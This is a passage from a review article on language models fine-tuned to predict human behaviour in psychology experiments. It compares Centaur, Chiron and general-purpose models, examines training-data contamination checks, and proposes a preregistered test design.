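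The critics' point about instructions largely holds, since removing them reduced the models' advantage by only 16%. Neglecting instructions does little harm in a familiar experiment, where the rest of the transcript shows what the task is. It matters much more when the rules change. If soup can now burn, the instructions may be the only warning before the first pot is ruined, and a model that makes little use of them will predict that people behave as they did before.

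Critics, among them Namazova and colleagues (2025), have also questioned whether these models treat every experiment as a sequence in which order matters. Oh and Gobet tested this by shuffling the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, and shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling changed the predictions. The models responded correctly both times, but the test included only one experiment of each kind.

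### Choices the model makes by itself

In all these tests, the model predicted a real person's next choice from that person's earlier choices. A simulated participant has to continue from its own choices, so its errors can build up as Ross and Bagnell described. Binz and colleagues ran this kind of simulation in three experiments.

In the two-option gambling task, simulated participants earned 54.1 points on average and real participants earned 52.8. The researchers judged these results equivalent because they were within three points of each other, but that margin is slightly larger than the standard deviation of the real participants' scores. The simulated participants also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In the two-step task, some simulated participants planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded, and others mixed the two, as real participants do.

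In the third experiment, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial player in economic games. Centaur, in the role of a participant, correctly predicted people's moves 64% of the time and the artificial player's moves 35% of the time. Real participants had also been more accurate about people than about the artificial player.

These results are encouraging, but the first two experiments were among those used in training, and the comparisons used summary statistics such as points earned. Simulated participants could match real participants on these statistics and still respond differently to, for example, three losses in a row.

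### Smaller models and unfamiliar experiments

Oh and Gobet also examined how large such a model has to be. They fine-tuned 14 models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. For new people in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. Fine-tuning improved the cross-entropy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, and moving from there to a fine-tuned model with 14 billion gained only another 0.019. Their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. (This isn't comparable with the original 0.44, because Oh and Gobet averaged over tasks rather than over responses.)

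More participants didn't help much either. The gain from each doubling of the largest model's training data shrank from 0.016 to 0.008. Every training set included all 160 experiments, so these results don't show how much adding new kinds of experiment would help.

They then tested the models on 18 experiments from a newer collection, Psych-201, that were not in the training data. The scores of the eight most comparable models had been within 0.028 of one another on familiar experiments, but ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on the new ones, where the largest model did best. Without fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.869, which only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat. This suggests that for an unfamiliar experiment, using a larger general-purpose model can help more than fine-tuning a smaller one on ten million recorded choices. It doesn't show that fine-tuning was useless,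 because most of the fine-tuned models that did worse were much smaller.

### Programmers reading code

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on tasks further from its training data. It used nine published studies in which people read computer code and then predicted its output, looked for errors or rated its readability. Centaur had a lower overall cross-entropy than Llama, 1.63 compared with 1.85, and did significantly better in seven of the studies. Of the other two, one showed no significant difference and Llama was slightly better in the other. Both models did badly in the three studies with longer written answers, with cross-entropies above 4.

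Lehmen and colleagues then removed information from the transcripts, as Oh and Gobet had. Centaur benefited more than Llama from the code and the task description, while Llama depended more on the person's earlier answers. This is further evidence against the claim that Centaur uses only past choices.

The same experiment revealed a weakness in comparisons between Centaur and Llama. With no useful information, Centaur was still much closer to people's answers than Llama was. Lehmen and colleagues think this is because most answers were a single character, as in many psychology experiments, and Centaur had learned to expect that. If Llama gave 13% of its probability to text that couldn't be an answer, this would add 0.14 to its cross-entropy, as much as Centaur's average lead on Psych-101. Llama can pick up the format from earlier answers in a long transcript, so the real effect is probably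 smaller. Researchers could remove this effect by considering only the valid responses and rescaling each model's probabilities to add up to one.

### Individuals and crowds

More recent general-purpose models are a tougher comparison than Llama 3.1. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 12 tasks. Six tasks involved predicting moves in economic games or answers to personality questionnaires. The others involved inferring someone's personality or age, playing a game to win, and applying knowledge of behavioural science. Most tasks were scored both on how well a model predicted each person and on how closely its predictions as a whole matched the spread of people's answers.

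Centaur came second at matching the spread but 18th at predicting individuals. Claude Opus 5 was first for individuals and third for the spread, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was second and first. In these examples from the results, Llama 3.3 is a close relative of Centaur's starting model and has the same number of parameters:

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Centaur | Best of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move in a game, average error on a scale of 0 to 100 | 27.0 | 23.3 | 17.7 (Claude Opus 5) |
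| One missing questionnaire answer, accuracy | 43.9% | 36.1% | 49.0% (Claude Opus 5) |
| First moves in games, distance from the human spread | 24.2 | 16.9 | 16.3 (a model trained on survey data) |
| Questionnaire answers from age, sex and so on, distance from the human spread | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.43 (Centaur) |

The two scores can conflict. Suppose 60% of people like a certain person answer "agree" and 40% answer "disagree". A model that always predicts "agree" is right 60% of the time, but its simulated population never disagrees. A model that answers "agree" at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but it reproduces the population's split. This may partly explain why Centaur ranked low at predicting individuals. Its answers varied almost as much as people's, with a standard deviation 93% of the human one, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose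 models. Scoring the probabilities with cross-entropy, which favours the true proportions, would avoid the conflict.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two general-purpose models on 649,394 examples of the same kinds of task. The models' match to the spread of human responses improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individuals' responses improved by only 4% to 12%. The test examples were new, but the games and questionnaires came from the same sources as those used in training, so these gains don't show how well the models would transfer to tasks from other sources.

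### Chiron

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo et al., 2026) presents Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and social science experiments. The researchers started from Qwen3.6, an open language model with 35 billion parameters, and trained it on three tasks at once: inferring a person's psychological traits from their records, predicting withheld answers, and simulating groups of participants in experiments.

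They compared its predictions of individuals with those of the original Qwen3.6 and three recent general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Test | Chiron | Other four models |
|---|---|---|
| New people, 25 familiar kinds of data | 52.2% | 38.9% to 42.5% |
| Four questionnaires left out of prediction training | 39.1% | 31.2% to 37.0% |

Chiron's lead over the best other model fell from 9.7 percentage points to 2.1 on four new questionnaires. Three of the four weren't entirely new, because they also appear in the list of questionnaires for the trait task. Most of Chiron's advantage therefore depends on training on the kind of data it is tested on.

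The group simulations used 63 experiments for training and 15 for testing. Published studies rarely include each participant's answers, so the researchers created artificial ones. They took answers from several language models and edited them until the averages, spreads and effects matched the published figures.

The spread matters because researchers usually report an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a treatment raises ratings by 0.5 and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the effect size is 0.5. If simulated people's ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.25, the same difference gives an effect size of 2. The three general-purpose models made this kind of error. Their average errors in effect size ranged from 1.25 to 3.90, compared with 0.80 for the original Qwen3.6 and 0.22 for Chiron.

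Ye and colleagues blame the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant, because it concentrates the model's answers on the most typical ones. In 53 tests of whether an effect was statistically significant, Chiron correctly found no effect in 14 cases, compared with two to five for the other models. But it also found fewer of the real effects, 20 compared with 29 to 31. The study didn't compare Chiron with Centaur.

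### When a held-out experiment isn't new

Leaving an experiment out of the fine-tuning data doesn't remove it from the text on which the language model first trained. Binz and colleagues looked for memorised text with a method called LogProber. It adds up the log probability a model gives to each successive token and fits a curve to the running total:

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

Here x is the position in the text. If a model has memorised a passage, after only a few words it predicts the rest almost with certainty, so the total soon stops changing and B is large. The researchers applied this test to each experiment in Psych-101 and found no sign of memorisation.

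However, they checked only the text before the first human choice, and they had written the transcripts themselves, so Llama could have trained on a paper about the experiment that didn't contain that wording. A paper's conclusions may also be more useful to a model than its exact words. If a model learns from an article that people in the two-step task tend to repeat a first choice that led to a reward, it can use this whether the task's story involves spaceships or magic carpets.

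The untuned model's scores give a rough idea of how much earlier exposure to text about the experiments helped. On the magic-carpet experiment, Llama scored 0.63, slightly better than the 0.69 expected from guessing between two options. Its input also included each participant's earlier choices, so text about the task in its training data can't have helped much. Fine-tuning might still have taught Centaur to make better use of that text. The 15 experiments used to test Chiron and the nine programming studies had also been published, and the questionnaire answers in *BehaviorBench* come from a public dataset.

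Using published findings is sensible for predicting behaviour in a well-studied task. It becomes a problem when someone treats the result as evidence that the model would also predict people's behaviour in an environment nobody has studied, such as a kitchen with a new rule.

### How much human data pre-training replaces

Llama's predictions of new participants suggest that pre-training can replace a good deal of human data for tasks that are easily described in text. But the tests of Centaur on new experiments didn't compare it with a model trained on other participants in those experiments, so they don't show how much data from a new experiment Centaur could replace. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that the people in Psych-101 come mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations, and more text won't necessarily correct for that.

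A direct test would use experiments run after the language model's training text was collected, and would keep the results private until every model had made its predictions. Researchers could design 20 experiments in two versions each, identical except that one version's instructions include an unfamiliar rule that should change what people do. With 100 participants per version, at the $11 per participant that Zhang and colleagues paid, this would cost $44,000. Researchers would compare a Centaur-style model with its untuned base, a cognitive model and local models trained on 10, 25 and 50 of each version's participants, testing all of them on the other 50. The number of participants a local model needs to match the Centaur-style model would show how much human data the general model replaces.

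Researchers should also fine-tune several general models on 20, 40, 80 and 160 experiments, keeping the total number of choices the same, because Oh and Gobet could not measure how much a greater variety of experiments helps. To separate the effect of knowing published findings from that of general knowledge, they could pre-train two smaller language models on the same text, but remove psychology papers and articles about them from one model's copy. If the gap between the two models were large on published experiments but disappeared on the unpublished ones, reading about the published experiments would explain it. The paired versions would test whether a model uses the instructions, because only the instructions show that the rule has changed until the first result appears in the transcript.
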